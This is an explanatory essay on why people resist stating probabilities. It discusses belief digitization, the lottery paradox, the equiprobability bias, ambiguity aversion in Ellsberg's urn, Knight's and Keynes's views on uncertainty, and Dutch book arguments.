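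People also don't generally push the probabilities they state towards 0% or 100%. *Cognitive uncertainty* reports that survey answers about matters such as inflation and share prices tend to err towards the middle, because people overestimate unlikely events and underestimate likely ones. This fits the snail experiments, in which people gave moderate probabilities when asked and seemed to forget them only in the next step.

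### What it costs to hear 30% as "no"

A shop owner hears that there is a 30% chance of a flood tonight. Sandbags cost $100 and would keep the water out. Without them, a flood would do $1,000 of damage. Sandbags are worth buying if the chance of a flood multiplied by $1,000 is more than $100, which is true whenever the chance is above 10%.

An owner who hears 30% as "no" saves $100 on sandbags each night but loses an average of $300 to damage. The owner may be slow to notice the mistake, because the shop stays dry on seven nights out of ten and the decision looks sensible.

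Rounding is sometimes harmless. Suppose the owner hears anything below 50% as "no" and anything above it as "yes". The owner is then right to do nothing at 5% and to buy sandbags at 80%. All the mistakes fall between 10% and 50%, where the owner should buy sandbags but doesn't. If sandbags cost $600, the owner should buy them only above 60%, and the mistake would be buying them between 50% and 60%. A forecaster who doesn't know the price of sandbags can't know which of these mistakes rounding will cause.

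An owner who digitizes might hear the forecast correctly, repeat the 30% to a customer, and still decide to store tomorrow's delivery in the basement.

### The case for simply believing things

People would get very little done if they kept track of every possibility. With two possibilities at each step, a chain of ten steps has 1,024 routes. Johnson and Hill argue that someone who can follow only one route should follow the most likely one, and that digitizing is a reasonable strategy. *Belief digitization* similarly suggests that people digitize because imagining what would happen in a hypothetical world takes effort and is hard to do for several worlds at once.

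Plans and conversation also depend on settled beliefs. Two friends who arrange to meet at the station at six assume that it will be open. If one asks when the train leaves, the other says "ten past" without attaching a probability. They can go back to the probabilities if they have a reason to, such as news of a strike.

Small doubts accumulate as an argument gets longer. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all five are right is only 59%. A person who takes each step for granted will overlook this and treat the conclusion as settled.

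### A lottery with 1,000 tickets

Philosophers disagree about how belief relates to credence, the degree of confidence a person has in a claim. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, Jackson describes three main positions. On the threshold view, believing a claim means having a credence in it at or above some level. Some philosophers put the level at 100%, some put it lower, and others let it vary with the stakes. A second group instead treats a credence as a belief about probability, so that a 50% credence in heads is the belief that heads has a 50% chance. Dualists hold that people have both attitudes and that neither can be reduced to the other.

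The lottery paradox, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg set out in 1961, is the best-known difficulty for the threshold view. Suppose the threshold is 95%, and a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, so a person who knows the odds believes that ticket 1 will lose, that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. If the person can combine these beliefs, they must believe that every ticket will lose, even though they know that one will win.

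This goes wrong because each extra ticket takes a tenth of a percentage point off the chance that they all lose, and a person who simply believes each claim has no record of these reductions. Tickets 1 and 2 have a 99.8% chance of both losing, and the first 50 tickets have a 95% chance of all losing. Adding the 51st lowers the chance to 94.9%, which is below the threshold.

Defenders of the threshold view have two obvious replies. The first, which was Kyburg's own, is to deny that a person who believes two claims must also believe that both are true. But people combine beliefs in this way whenever they draw a conclusion from more than one premise, so denying the rule is a large concession. The second is to raise the threshold to 100%. Then nobody has to believe that ticket 1 will lose, but people may also be unable to believe that the station will be open at six unless they are willing to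 call themselves certain of it.

A dualist can say that the ticket holder is 99.9% confident of losing but doesn't believe it outright. This fits the way people talk. Before the draw, the holder says "I'll almost certainly lose". After reading the winning number in a newspaper, they say "I lost", even if the chance of a misprint is greater than one in 1,000. High confidence alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. On this view, people need beliefs to set aside small chances of error while they reason, and credences to keep track of those chances in case they matter.

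Jackson regards the digitization experiments as tentative support for dualism, because people seem to treat the same claim as uncertain in one task and as true in the next. A defender of the threshold view could answer that people in the experiments had only a credence, about 66%, and failed to use it in a harder calculation. Many people who are 66% sure of something wouldn't say they believe it. The experiments show that people neglect the less likely possibility, which fits either explanation. A philosopher can hold any of the three positions and still act on probabilities.

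### Probability and humility

Stating a belief as a probability might also make people more willing to admit they could be wrong. Nelson, McGregor and Lombrozo, in *Intellectual Humility and Probabilistic Belief*, give the example of two people who believe that nuclear power is safe. One simply believes it, while the other thinks it is probably true. If pressed for a number, both might say 80%, but only the second person's belief itself includes the chance of error.

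The researchers expected people who are humbler about their knowledge to express more of their beliefs as probabilities. They gave 279 students 20 claims about politics, religion, morality and science, and asked whether their view on each was better described as believing something to be true or as believing it with some probability. On average, students chose the probability option for just under nine claims. None of four standard measures of intellectual humility predicted who chose it more often, once the researchers allowed for how sure the students were. The hypothesis also failed in two samples of 269 and 270 people chosen to represent the US population.

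In those two samples, Nelson and colleagues also measured how humble people were about each particular belief, for instance by asking whether their views on legalising marijuana were as likely to be wrong as other views. People were humbler about the political and moral beliefs that they expressed as probabilities, even after the researchers accounted for how sure they were of them. Their general humility, by contrast, predicted little about how they framed their beliefs.

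Nelson and colleagues point out that this is only a correlation, so it doesn't show that teaching people to use probabilities would make them humbler. The correlation may also come partly from overlap between the questions, since someone who chooses "true with some probability" has already admitted they might be wrong, and the humility questions cover much the same thing.

The students were more likely to choose probabilities for scientific claims than for political, moral or religious ones. They were also more likely to choose a plain "true" for claims about what people ought to do than for claims about how things are. The instructions had illustrated the difference by saying that a person might be 90% sure that a Van Gogh is worth more than a Picasso, but find it odd to put a percentage on whether Van Gogh was the better painter.

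## Why "it's random" is taken to mean "no answer"

People often decline to give a probability because they regard an event as random. A football fan asked about Saturday's match may say that anything can happen, meaning that the question has no answer. The fan has confused which team will win with how likely each team is to win, which people can estimate even if chance prevents them from knowing the result.

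A fair coin is the clearest case. Nobody knows how the next toss will land, but everyone knows the probability of heads is one half. That is enough to predict that 100 tosses will give between 40 and 60 heads, and the prediction will be right about 96% of the time. Someone who thought there was no answer to how the coin will land would have no reason to refuse to pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar on heads.

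The confusion may come partly from how people use the word "random". In the six experiments of *Are random events perceived as rare?* (2020), people considered unlikely outcomes more random than likely ones, even when the same blind process produced both. So someone who calls an event random may mean that it would surprise them, which is already a rough judgment of its probability.

### How much chance takes away

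The football fan is right that chance limits what a forecaster can do. With a fair coin, the best policy is to say 50% every time, which earns a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 90% for heads on a hunch will score 0.01 after heads and 0.81 after tails, an average of 0.41. Skill doesn't help, because nothing a person can observe before the toss indicates how the coin will land.

Most questions leave more room for skill than that. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who always says 30% will average 0.21. Someone with a radar image can do better by saying 80% on some days and 5% on others. But the radar is useless for a date a year away, so the forecaster has to use the base rate for that time of year. The more an outcome depends on chance, the closer a forecaster should stay to the base rate, which is still an answer.

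According to Knowt's *The Superforecaster's Mindset*, a set of study notes on Tetlock and Gardner's book, superforecasters (the most accurate participants in the intelligence tournaments) start between 35% and 65% when chance plays a large part, as in currency markets, and then adjust in small steps. That range suits a question such as whether the euro will rise this month, for which the base rate is near one half, but it is far too high for whether the euro will lose half its value.

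### Two dice and the belief that random means equal

Some people make the opposite mistake and give every random outcome the same probability. Psychologists call this the equiprobability bias. In the classic example, many people think two dice are as likely to total 11 as 12. *The Equiprobability Bias from a Mathematical and Psychological Perspective* (Gauvrit and Morsanyi, 2014) traces this example to a problem from the early 17th century.

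The combinations are easier to count if one die is red and the other blue. There are 36, all equally likely. Only one, a six on each die, makes 12, so the probability of 12 is 1/36. A total of 11 can come from a red five and a blue six or from a red six and a blue five, so its probability is 2/36. People who call the two totals equally likely have counted "a five and a six" as one combination.

The wording of a question can change which cases people count. Gauvrit and Morsanyi describe an experiment in which Fox and Rottenstreich asked people for the chance that "Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week". People tended to say 50%, as if there were two cases, Sunday and not Sunday. When asked for the chance that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, they thought of seven cases and leaned towards one in seven.

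Morsanyi, Handley and Serpell, in *Making heads or tails of probability*, gave people several problems of this kind, and the results varied enormously. In one, a teacher draws a name from a hat containing the names of nine boys and six girls. Of 53 people without special training, only 9% thought a boy and a girl were equally likely to win. Another problem concerns a man with two children, at least one of them a boy, and asks for the chance that both are boys. The intended answer is one in three, because boy–girl, girl–boy and boy–boy are equally likely. Here 96% chose the "equal" answer of one half, and so did 89% of another group that had practised with dice and coins. (The puzzle is a harsh test, since one half is correct if, for example, someone met one of the children at random and it was a boy.)

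These people can't have believed that random outcomes are always equally likely, or they would have failed the raffle problem too. They seem to have assumed equal chances when they had trouble listing the cases.

Education may encourage the assumption that random outcomes are equally likely. Advance HE, a British higher-education charity, describes a project that started from a large study in which more advanced psychology students wrongly answered "equally likely" more often than students with no training in statistics. Gauvrit and Morsanyi point out that lessons on probability rely on fair coins, dice and shuffled cards. The usual classroom formula, the number of favourable cases divided by the total number of cases, also works only if the cases are equally likely.

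They nevertheless think that people have a sound idea of randomness. Under one mathematical definition, an endless series of heads and tails is random only if no computer program much shorter than a long stretch of the series can produce that stretch. A series with 90% heads is not random in this sense, because a program can use the imbalance to encode it more briefly. Randomness in this sense does imply equally likely outcomes, and people go wrong when they extend the rule to combinations, such as the total of two dice. But this definition is much narrower than the everyday one. Most people would say that a dropped drawing pin lands at random, even though it may land point up far more often than point down.

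### Knowable events get bolder numbers

Even when people are willing to give a probability, how random an event seems affects the number they choose. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, give the example of a chess match and a hand of poker, each with one player who is 25% stronger than the other. Most people would give the stronger player a better chance of winning at chess than at poker, because luck matters less in chess. The researchers expected people to give more extreme probabilities, closer to 0% or 100%, when an event seemed knowable, and less extreme ones when it seemed random.

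They first tried the idea on 75 basketball fans. One group of 34 read that the Chicago Bulls would play the Detroit Pistons on 21 March and, on average, gave the Bulls a 72% chance of winning. The other 41 read that the teams would meet on three dates, including 21 March, and gave the Bulls 63% for the same game. Seeing several dates may remind fans that the same two teams can produce different results, even though the dates are no evidence about which team is better.

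The gap was about as large for a second game (73% against 63%) and almost disappeared for a third (61% against 60%), though fans who saw a single date gave more varied answers about all three. The two groups also gave similar ratings of how knowable a typical professional game was. The wording clearly changed the answers, but we can't tell why from this demonstration.

Four larger studies tested the explanation. In the first, 150 college basketball fans gave probabilities for 28 tournament games and rated how much the results depended on knowledge or on chance. For each extra point towards "knowable" on a seven-point scale, their answers were 3.7 percentage points further from 50%. For comparison, one place in the tournament's official ranking of teams was associated with a difference of 4.2 percentage points.

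The second study covered 12 subjects. People rated the relative size of the Atlantic and Indian Oceans as highly knowable, and 43% of their answers were either 0% or 100%. They rated a football match between Italy and Germany as mostly chance, and only 2% of their answers were that extreme. Of course, the Atlantic might simply be a clearer winner than Germany. To allow for this, the researchers also asked people how the two oceans, teams or cities compared in strength, then worked out how strongly a given difference affected the probability. In their model,

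odds = (strength of A ÷ strength of B)ᵏ

where k measures how sensitive a person is to the evidence. If A is twice as strong as B, a k of 1 gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%, and a k of 2 gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. The subjects that people found more knowable tended to have a higher k.

People in the third study judged which city in each pair of American cities had the higher average temperature over the past year and, for the same pairs, which had been warmer on an arbitrary day. The average k was 2.17 for the year and 1.53 for the day. If someone rated one city twice as warm as another, those values correspond to probabilities of about 82% and 74% that it was warmer. The difference makes sense because a city that is colder over the year is still warmer on some days.

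The result of the fourth study is harder to justify. In it, 100 students first predicted a series of Xs and Os, which half were told had a pattern and half were told was random. All of them then estimated which of two cities would be warmer on 1 July. The students who had looked for a pattern gave probabilities 2.9 points further from 50%, although the weather questions were the same. This is the weakest of the four studies, because the effect is small and the groups hardly differed in how knowable they rated the weather overall.

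### Better separation, worse calibration

Bolder numbers did not make people more or less accurate overall. Tannenbaum and colleagues scored the three studies that had usable outcomes and found no reliable link between Brier scores and how knowable an event seemed, because two effects roughly cancelled out. People who saw events as more knowable had better resolution, meaning their probabilities differed more between events that happened and events that didn't. But they were also more overconfident, so their calibration was worse.

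This can happen, for example, in a season where half the games have a strong favourite that wins 75% of the time and the other half have a slight favourite that wins 55% of the time. A cautious fan, who thinks sport is mostly luck, gives every favourite a 60% chance. A bolder fan gives the slight favourites 60% and the strong ones 90%.

Favourites win 65% of all games, so the cautious fan is only five points out overall, but can't tell a listener which favourites are safer. The bolder fan can, but is 15 points too confident about the strong ones. Both average a Brier score of 0.23, because 60% and 90% are equally far from the 75% of games that strong favourites win. A fan who gave the correct probability for each group would score about 0.22. The bolder fan gains resolution by giving the two kinds of game different numbers, which replacing every 60% with 80% would not do.

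Whether boldness helps people's scores therefore depends on how hard the questions are. In all three studies, seeing an event as knowable tended to improve scores on easy questions and worsen them on hard ones. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest reminding people of the role of chance in subjects where they tend to be overconfident. Imagining how an event could turn out differently is a well-known remedy for overconfidence, and it may work because it reminds people of chance.

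The same researchers cite a 1987 experiment in which people claimed complete certainty for 25% of their answers to trivia questions but for only 1.3% of their forecasts of basketball games. The trivia answers already existed, so people could be wrong only because of their own ignorance, which they seem to be worse at allowing for than chance.

Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023), in *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, found a similar weakness in three experiments. They asked, for example, how long a randomly chosen worker in Philadelphia takes to commute, and had people divide 100% among several ranges of minutes. People's answers were about as spread out as the real commuting times. They should have been more spread out, because people didn't know the real distribution and might have centred theirs on the wrong value. People were aware of their ignorance but didn't know how to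 include it in their numbers.

### A boxer, a wrestler and a coin

Some people respond to ignorance by giving no number. The blogger Rolf Nelson (2008), in *The reluctance to give probabilities*, imagines someone who has no idea whether the world's greatest boxer or the world's greatest wrestler would win a fight between them. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa held that such a person should give the wrestler a 50% chance, the same as heads on a fair coin. Most people are reluctant to say 50% for the fight, though they are happy to say it for the coin.

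Nelson offers three possible reasons. One is that the coin's 50% rests on solid knowledge while the fighter's 50% rests on almost none, so leaving the answer blank reminds people that the number would be worth little. Another is that people may see no point in a rough guess if they could easily find out more later. The third, which Nelson favours, is that people fear looking foolish. After the fight, somebody will explain that wrestlers always win such contests and that any sensible person would have known it, which no one can say about a coin toss.

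There is also a good reason to be wary when money is involved. A stranger who offers a bet on the fight may have seen both men train. Anyone who accepts is then likely to lose, even if 50% was a fair summary of what they knew. With a fair coin, the stranger can't have extra knowledge. This is a reason to refuse the bet on the fight, or to lower the probability of winning it once the stranger has picked a side, but it doesn't apply to someone who has only been asked for an opinion.

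### How far news would move a number

The coin and the fight have the same probability but different weights of evidence, an idea that goes back to the economist John Maynard Keynes. The difference shows when news arrives. If the organisers announce that the rules forbid grappling, the wrestler's chances fall sharply, but it is hard to think of an announcement that would do the same to a fair coin's chances before the toss.

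Two urns make the difference measurable. The first contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. The second contains 100 balls that are red or black in an unknown proportion, and a person has no reason to think any proportion more likely than another. The chance of drawing red is 50% from either urn. If the person draws a red ball from each urn and puts it back, the chance that the next ball is red stays at 50% for the first urn but rises to 67% for the second. After ten reds in a row from each, the chances would be 50% and 92%.

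Weight also affects how extreme a probability should be. Tannenbaum and colleagues give the example of an election poll, where the strength of the evidence is the share of voters who favour a candidate and its weight is the size and quality of the poll. If six out of ten randomly chosen voters favour one of two candidates, and nothing else is known, the chance that this candidate has a majority in the whole electorate is about 73%. If 600 out of 1,000 randomly chosen voters do, the strength is still 60%, but a majority is practically certain.

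A bare "50%" is therefore incomplete, and someone who feels uneasy about giving it for the fight has good reason. They can fix this by adding a few words, such as "50%, but I know nothing about fighting". Refusing to answer conveys their lack of information but hides that they don't favour either side.

### Ellsberg's urn

Many people also prefer to bet on probabilities they know. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) used this preference to challenge the theory that rational people always act on probabilities.

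Ellsberg came up with the urn that holds 30 red balls and an unknown mix of two other colours. In the version on EconPort, an economics teaching site, the other colours are black and yellow, and a person wins $100 for betting on the right colour. Ellsberg's argument uses two pairs of bets.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60 balls) | Yellow (the rest) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
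| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Many people choose red from the first two bets and "black or yellow" from the last two. Each choice looks reasonable alone because its chance of winning is known, but no set of probabilities fits both. Someone who prefers red to black because it is likelier to win must think that black has a chance of less than 1/3. Yellow must then have a chance of more than 1/3, which makes "red or yellow" a better bet than the "black or yellow" they chose.

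The choices also break a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage had proposed for rational decisions. Under this rule, a person should ignore any colour that pays the same whichever bet they take. Yellow pays nothing on either bet in the first pair and $100 on either bet in the second. Ignoring it leaves the same choice between red and black both times, so anyone who picks red in the first pair should pick "red or yellow" in the second.

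### Is it a mistake to prefer the known chance?

Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion, and *Ellsberg 1961* (Moscati, 2024) surveys the many experiments and theories that followed. Ellsberg wrote that "many reasonable people" neither follow Savage's rules in these situations nor wish to. He considered their behaviour "deliberate and orderly", not a mistake. People who misread a sum will usually correct it when someone points out the error, but some people still prefer the known chance after they have understood Savage's rule.

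Their choices can also follow a consistent policy, such as judging each bet by its worst case. At worst, red has a 1/3 chance of winning and black has none, so they take red. "Red or yellow" has at worst a 1/3 chance and "black or yellow" a 2/3 chance, so they take "black or yellow". This is a sensible precaution if someone hostile may have filled the urn.

The preference can lead people to pass up good opportunities. For example, an established treatment might work for 40% of patients and a new one for somewhere between 30% and 80%, with a doctor's best estimate being 55%. A patient who looks only at worst cases will choose the established treatment and give up an estimated 15 percentage points in their chance of recovery. The patient would make the same choice even if the doctor's best estimate were 75%, because they ignore that estimate.

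A person who distrusts the unknown urn, but may choose which colour to bet on, can toss a fair coin to pick red or black. Their chance of winning is then exactly 50% whatever the urn contains. If it held 90 red balls and 10 black ones, they would have a 90% chance half the time and a 10% chance the other half. They therefore have no good reason to pay extra for the known urn. This argument doesn't work when somebody else chooses the colour, or for a patient who can't bet on the treatment failing.

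Ambiguity aversion does not seem to be an error in every case. Paying a little to avoid an unknown chance is a matter of taste or prudence, while paying a lot is often a mistake. But even the people Ellsberg considered reasonable give only limited support to "nobody can know". Ellsberg argued that nobody could infer meaningful probabilities from their choices in these situations. They can still see that black has at most a two-in-three chance, and they would reject a bet that is worth taking only if the chance is higher. A forecaster who has to give a single number for black can still say one in three, and revise it as soon as a few balls are drawn.

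### "It was meant to be"

People who believe in fate reject the idea that important events are random. In *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015), the psychologist behind the forecasting tournaments describes lottery winners who chose their numbers from relatives' birthdays and feel they were bound to win. Tetlock says superforecasters consider this nonsense, since somebody had to win.

Tetlock finds the same difference when people think about how they met their partner. Most couples can name a party they nearly missed or a job they nearly took elsewhere. Reminding ordinary people of these accidents makes them more convinced the relationship was meant to be, whereas superforecasters accept that they could easily have married someone else. According to Knowt's notes, the argument for fate is that the meeting was extremely unlikely, but it happened, so it must have been certain all along.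 This confuses knowing that something happened with having had good reason to expect it.

Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting* quotes the book's description of a questionnaire on belief in fate. People responded to statements such as "Everything happens for a reason" and "Randomness is often a factor in our personal lives". On a scale from 1 (total rejection of fate) to 9 (complete acceptance), American adults averaged near the middle. Students at the University of Pennsylvania scored a little lower, ordinary forecasters in the tournament lower still, and superforecasters lowest of all. Among the forecasters, stronger belief in fate had a statistically significant correlation with worse Brier scores, which measure accuracy.

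The passage doesn't give the number of people in each group or the size of the correlation. "Significant" only means that chance alone would rarely produce a correlation that large, and in a big sample even a tiny correlation can be significant. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a major analysis of the tournament, included 743 people. In a sample that size, a correlation of about 0.07 would be significant, and belief in fate would then account for about half a percent of the variation in accuracy. The paper doesn't include belief in fate among the key predictors of accuracy, which it lists as cognitive ability, political knowledge, open-mindedness, training, teamwork, time spent on each question and frequent updating.

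Even a strong correlation would not show what causes it. Superforecasters differ from the general public in intelligence, interests and probably education, any of which might be linked to both accuracy and a low fate score. They had also spent months or years being scored on their forecasts of uncertain events, which may have changed how they think about chance. Some of the statements are also ambiguous, since a physicist could agree that everything happens for a reason and mean only that every event has a cause.

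Belief in fate doesn't logically prevent anyone from forecasting well. A person who thinks God has already decided whether the two countries will sign a ceasefire, but hasn't been told the decision, is in the same position as Spiegelhalter's audience looking at a coin under a hand. They can believe the outcome is fixed and still give a ceasefire a 30% chance. The belief does harm if it leads them to think they know the plan, or that looking for evidence is pointless.

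## Whether a one-off event can have a probability

Some people who accept a 30% chance of rain reject a 30% chance that two particular countries will sign a ceasefire by 31 December. They understand that 30% doesn't mean "no", but they object that a probability describes many cases, and here there is only one. The countries will either sign or not, and nobody can run those months again to see how often they would sign.

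### Probabilities without a record

The philosopher John Stuart Mill made this objection in the first edition of *A System of Logic* (1843). The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had based probability partly on ignorance. Mill took this to mean that two outcomes are equally probable whenever people know no reason to expect one over the other. He thought that people needed experience to make this judgment, and that they call heads and tails equally probable because they have seen halfpennies land each way about equally often. Skyrms (2018), in *Mill's Conversion*, quotes Mill's remark that it would take strong evidence to persuade a rational person that "our ignorance can be coined into science".

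Mill gave up this position within three years. Other critics had already raised doubts when the astronomer John Herschel wrote to him in December 1845. Herschel pointed out that no card player has seen spades turn up as trumps exactly as often as hearts, yet players believe the chances are equal. He also asked how a million throws of one pair of dice could help anyone bet on a different pair. The assumption that the new dice will behave like the old ones is a judgment, since nobody has tested a million pairs. In the second edition, Mill withdrew the accusation that Laplace's theory contained a "fundamental fallacy".

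In 1928, the mathematician Richard von Mises took the stricter view that probability belongs to a long series of similar events, in which the share of a given result approaches a fixed value as the series grows. An insurer can speak of the probability of death within a year for 40-year-old men, but von Mises wrote that the phrase "has no meaning at all for us" when applied to one man.

Von Mises supported his claim that a single person has no probability of dying at a particular age by pointing out that each person belongs to many groups. In Broad's (1937) version of the example, Mr Smith has just turned 40 and is an English man, an English human being and a European human being. Each group has its own death rate, and von Mises saw no reason to single out one of them. Broad objected that this suggests Mr Smith has too many probabilities to choose from, and that the claim that he has none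 follows only from von Mises's definition of probability.

Defining probability by repeated cases also doesn't settle what people should do when they get only one chance. The American philosopher Charles Peirce, who likewise tied probability to repeated cases, recognized this problem and imagined someone who must draw a single card from one of two packs. One pack has 25 red cards and one black card, and the other has 25 black cards and one red. A red card brings eternal happiness and a black card eternal misery. Choosing the mostly black pack would be foolish, even though there will never be a second draw.

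### Knight's factory and Keynes's war

The economist Frank Knight gave the objection a more practical form in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), where he compared three ways of arriving at a probability. People can calculate the chances of a die because all throws are alike in every way that matters. They can't calculate the chance that a building will burn down, but they can count past fires in similar buildings. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory can do neither. The manufacturer makes an estimate, but the situation is "so entirely unique" that nobody can collect enough similar ones to learn how often such estimates are wrong.

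Knight used "risk" for chances that people can calculate or count, and "uncertainty" for those they can't, such as the chance that a new factory will fail. The distinction was part of his explanation of profit. An owner who knows how often buildings burn can treat fires as a regular cost, but can't do the same with the possible failure of a new factory.

Knight, whom people often cite for the view that unique events have no probability, conceded a good deal to the other side. He wrote that nothing is "absolutely unique any more than any two things are absolutely alike", so the difference between the factory and the fires is one of degree. He also accepted that the manufacturer forms an opinion about how likely the estimate is to be right. In the next chapter he says that if someone faces a single decision and treats it on its own, it makes no practical difference whether they can measure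 the uncertainty.

Knight even suggested a way to group unique decisions. People can look at the same manufacturer's judgments on all sorts of subjects, rather than at other factories, and ask how often those judgments were right. Knight thought people constantly do this but couldn't turn the results into a definite statistic. The organisers of the forecasting tournaments later produced such statistics by recording each volunteer's probabilities for many unrelated events.

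Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, wrote that roulette is not uncertain in his sense, that life expectancy is only slightly uncertain, and that even the weather is only moderately so. But he saw "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" for the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years' time, or the date when a new invention will become obsolete.

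Keynes added that people have to act anyway, and that they behave as if they had worked out the probabilities. They assume that the future will resemble the present, trust that current prices reflect future prospects, and copy everyone else. He thought this a flimsy basis for investment and blamed it for sudden changes in the markets.

Keynes denied that anyone could calculate the chance of war, but he did not deny that some opinions about it were better founded than others. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, explains that Keynes had a theory of how people can find grounds for belief under uncertainty, and that he treated uncertainty as a matter of degree. His examples also differ in how much evidence was available. In 1937, people could study rearmament and broken treaties to judge the prospect of a European war, but they had much less evidence about the price of copper in 1957.

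### "I don't know" as the rational answer

In *Radical uncertainty* (2020), the economist John Kay defends Knight and Keynes and summarises a book he wrote with Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. Kay and King accept probabilities for card games and motor accidents, where a stable process produces the results. They call most other uncertainty "radical" and say the rational response to it is generally "I don't know".

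In one example, Kay says Philadelphia is likely to be the capital of Pennsylvania, because a capital is usually one of the main cities. But Kay calls it meaningless to give this a probability of 0.7, since Philadelphia either is the capital or isn't. (The capital is Harrisburg.) By the same reasoning, nobody could say "50–50" about Spiegelhalter's covered coin, which is already either heads or tails. It is hard to accept "likely" and reject every number. Someone who thinks Philadelphia is likely could say whether they would rather win a prize if it is the capital or if a die lands on anything but six. If they prefer the die, they must think Philadelphia's chance is below five in six.

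Kay and King wrote before the coronavirus pandemic that people should expect an epidemic from a virus that did not yet exist. But Kay thinks it makes no sense to ask how probable it was that one would break out in Wuhan in December 2019.

A forecaster could give a crude answer. If such pandemics begin about once every 30 years, the chance of one beginning in any given month is roughly 1 in 360. Wuhan had about 1 in 700 of the world's people, so the chance that a pandemic would start there in that month was around 1 in 250,000. That estimate would have been useless to a hospital in Wuhan. But the same assumption gives the world about a 3% chance of a new pandemic each year, which would help a government decide how many masks to store.

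Kay and King also argue that people can't list everything that might happen. According to the CFA Institute, they point out that a person's probabilities can add up to 100% only if they cover every possible future. This is a serious problem for anyone assigning probabilities to all the ways the world might look in 2050. Forecasters avoid it by asking whether one event will happen. Together, "they sign by 31 December" and "they don't" cover every possible future, including those nobody has imagined.

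Kay and King recommend that, instead of assigning probabilities, people ask "What is going on here?" and make plans that can survive surprises. For example, banks would hold more capital than they seem to need. This is sensible, but extra capital costs money, so a bank still has to decide which surprises are likely enough to justify the expense.

Kay and King's favourite illustration is Barack Obama's decision in 2011 to raid a compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden might have been living. In *The Point Of Probabilities*, Kay writes that one CIA officer was 95% certain bin Laden was there, most advisers said about 80%, and a few said 40% or even 30%. Obama replied, "This is 50-50", and later complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty". Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, who study how officials assess uncertainty, took the remark as an estimate of about 50%. Kay and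 King think Obama meant only that he had to decide without knowing. According to UnHerd's *The madness of Mervyn King's uncertainty* (2020), they praise him for making a decision instead of combining the advisers' figures.

Kay and King may well be right about what Obama meant. But he presumably wouldn't have sent troops into Pakistan if the chance that bin Laden was there had been 2%. A president who would act at 50% but not at 2% is relying on at least a rough probability, even if he dislikes the numbers his advisers give him.

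### Sixty cents each way

Between the two world wars, Frank Ramsey, a colleague of Keynes at Cambridge, and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed the main alternative. They treated a probability as a person's degree of belief. On this view, an event can have a probability without belonging to a series, as long as someone has an opinion about it. But they argued that a person's probabilities have to be consistent with one another, and used bets to show why.

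The earlier buyer who paid $1.10 for tickets on both a signing and no signing, and got back $1, had accepted what philosophers call a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. The loss is certain even if the two prices add up to only slightly more than $1. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, each ticket costs 51 cents and the buyer always loses two cents.

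Prices that are too low cause the same trouble, because the person will also sell at their fair price and the bookmaker can buy both tickets from them.

| Fair price if they sign | Fair price if they don't | What a bookmaker can do | Certain loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cents | 60 cents | Sell the person both tickets | 20 cents |
| 40 cents | 40 cents | Buy both tickets from the person | 20 cents |
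| 30 cents | 70 cents | Nothing | None |
| 95 cents | 5 cents | Nothing | None |

A bookmaker can also guarantee a loss for someone whose prices break the other rules of probability. Suppose a person prices a ceasefire in November at 20 cents, one in December at 30 cents, and one in either month at 60 cents, and that the countries can sign only once. The bookmaker sells them the "either month" ticket for 60 cents and buys the two single-month tickets from them for 50 cents in total. If the countries sign in either month, the person collects a dollar on one ticket and owes a dollar on another. If they don't sign, no ticket pays out. Either way, the person loses 10 cents. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, each bet looks fair to the person on its own, and only the combination guarantees a loss.

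The betting argument can show that someone's beliefs are inconsistent, but not that they are accurate. The last row of the table describes someone who is 95% sure of a ceasefire, perhaps because of a dream. Their numbers are consistent, so no bookmaker can be certain of making money from them, but the person may still be wildly overconfident.

The argument also doesn't prove that everyone has a precise number for everything, because that is one of its assumptions. Second-hand book dealers buy books for less than they sell them for, and a person could treat tickets the same way. They might pay up to 30 cents for the ceasefire ticket, sell it for 50 cents or more, and refuse to trade in between. For the opposite ticket, the matching prices are 50 and 70 cents. A bookmaker who sells this person both tickets receives at most 80 cents and has to pay out a dollar. One who buys both pays at least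 $1.20 to get a dollar back. The bookmaker loses money either way, so the trick fails even though the person has no exact probability.

Kay's more basic objection is that rational people don't bet on most things. Kay and King neither know nor care which horse will win the 2025 Ascot Gold Cup, so no bookmaker can profit from their ignorance. Ramsey had already answered this in the 1920s. Someone who goes to the station is in effect betting that a train will run, and would stay at home if they thought it unlikely enough. Similarly, a shipping company that sends a vessel past the two warring countries is risking the ship on an opinion about the war. The company must either send the vessel or keep it in port, which also costs money, so it can't decline to bet as Kay can with the Gold Cup.

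In the 1950s, Leonard Savage made the argument without a bookmaker. He proposed rules for any kind of rational choice and proved that anyone who follows them chooses as if they had probabilities. The economist Milton Friedman concluded that economists could treat people as if they had a probability for every conceivable event. But people can choose this way without having any numbers in mind. Many people don't choose this way when presented with Ellsberg's urn, and Kay and King deny that rational people have to.

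### Every event is unique if you describe it fully

Degrees of belief have to be based on something, and past cases are the obvious place to start. The objection that there are no past cases of this war would also rule out probabilities for coin tosses, since no two tosses are the same. A toss at ten o'clock and one at eleven differ in the movement of the air, the force of the thumb and countless other ways. People group them together because they think these differences don't favour heads or tails.

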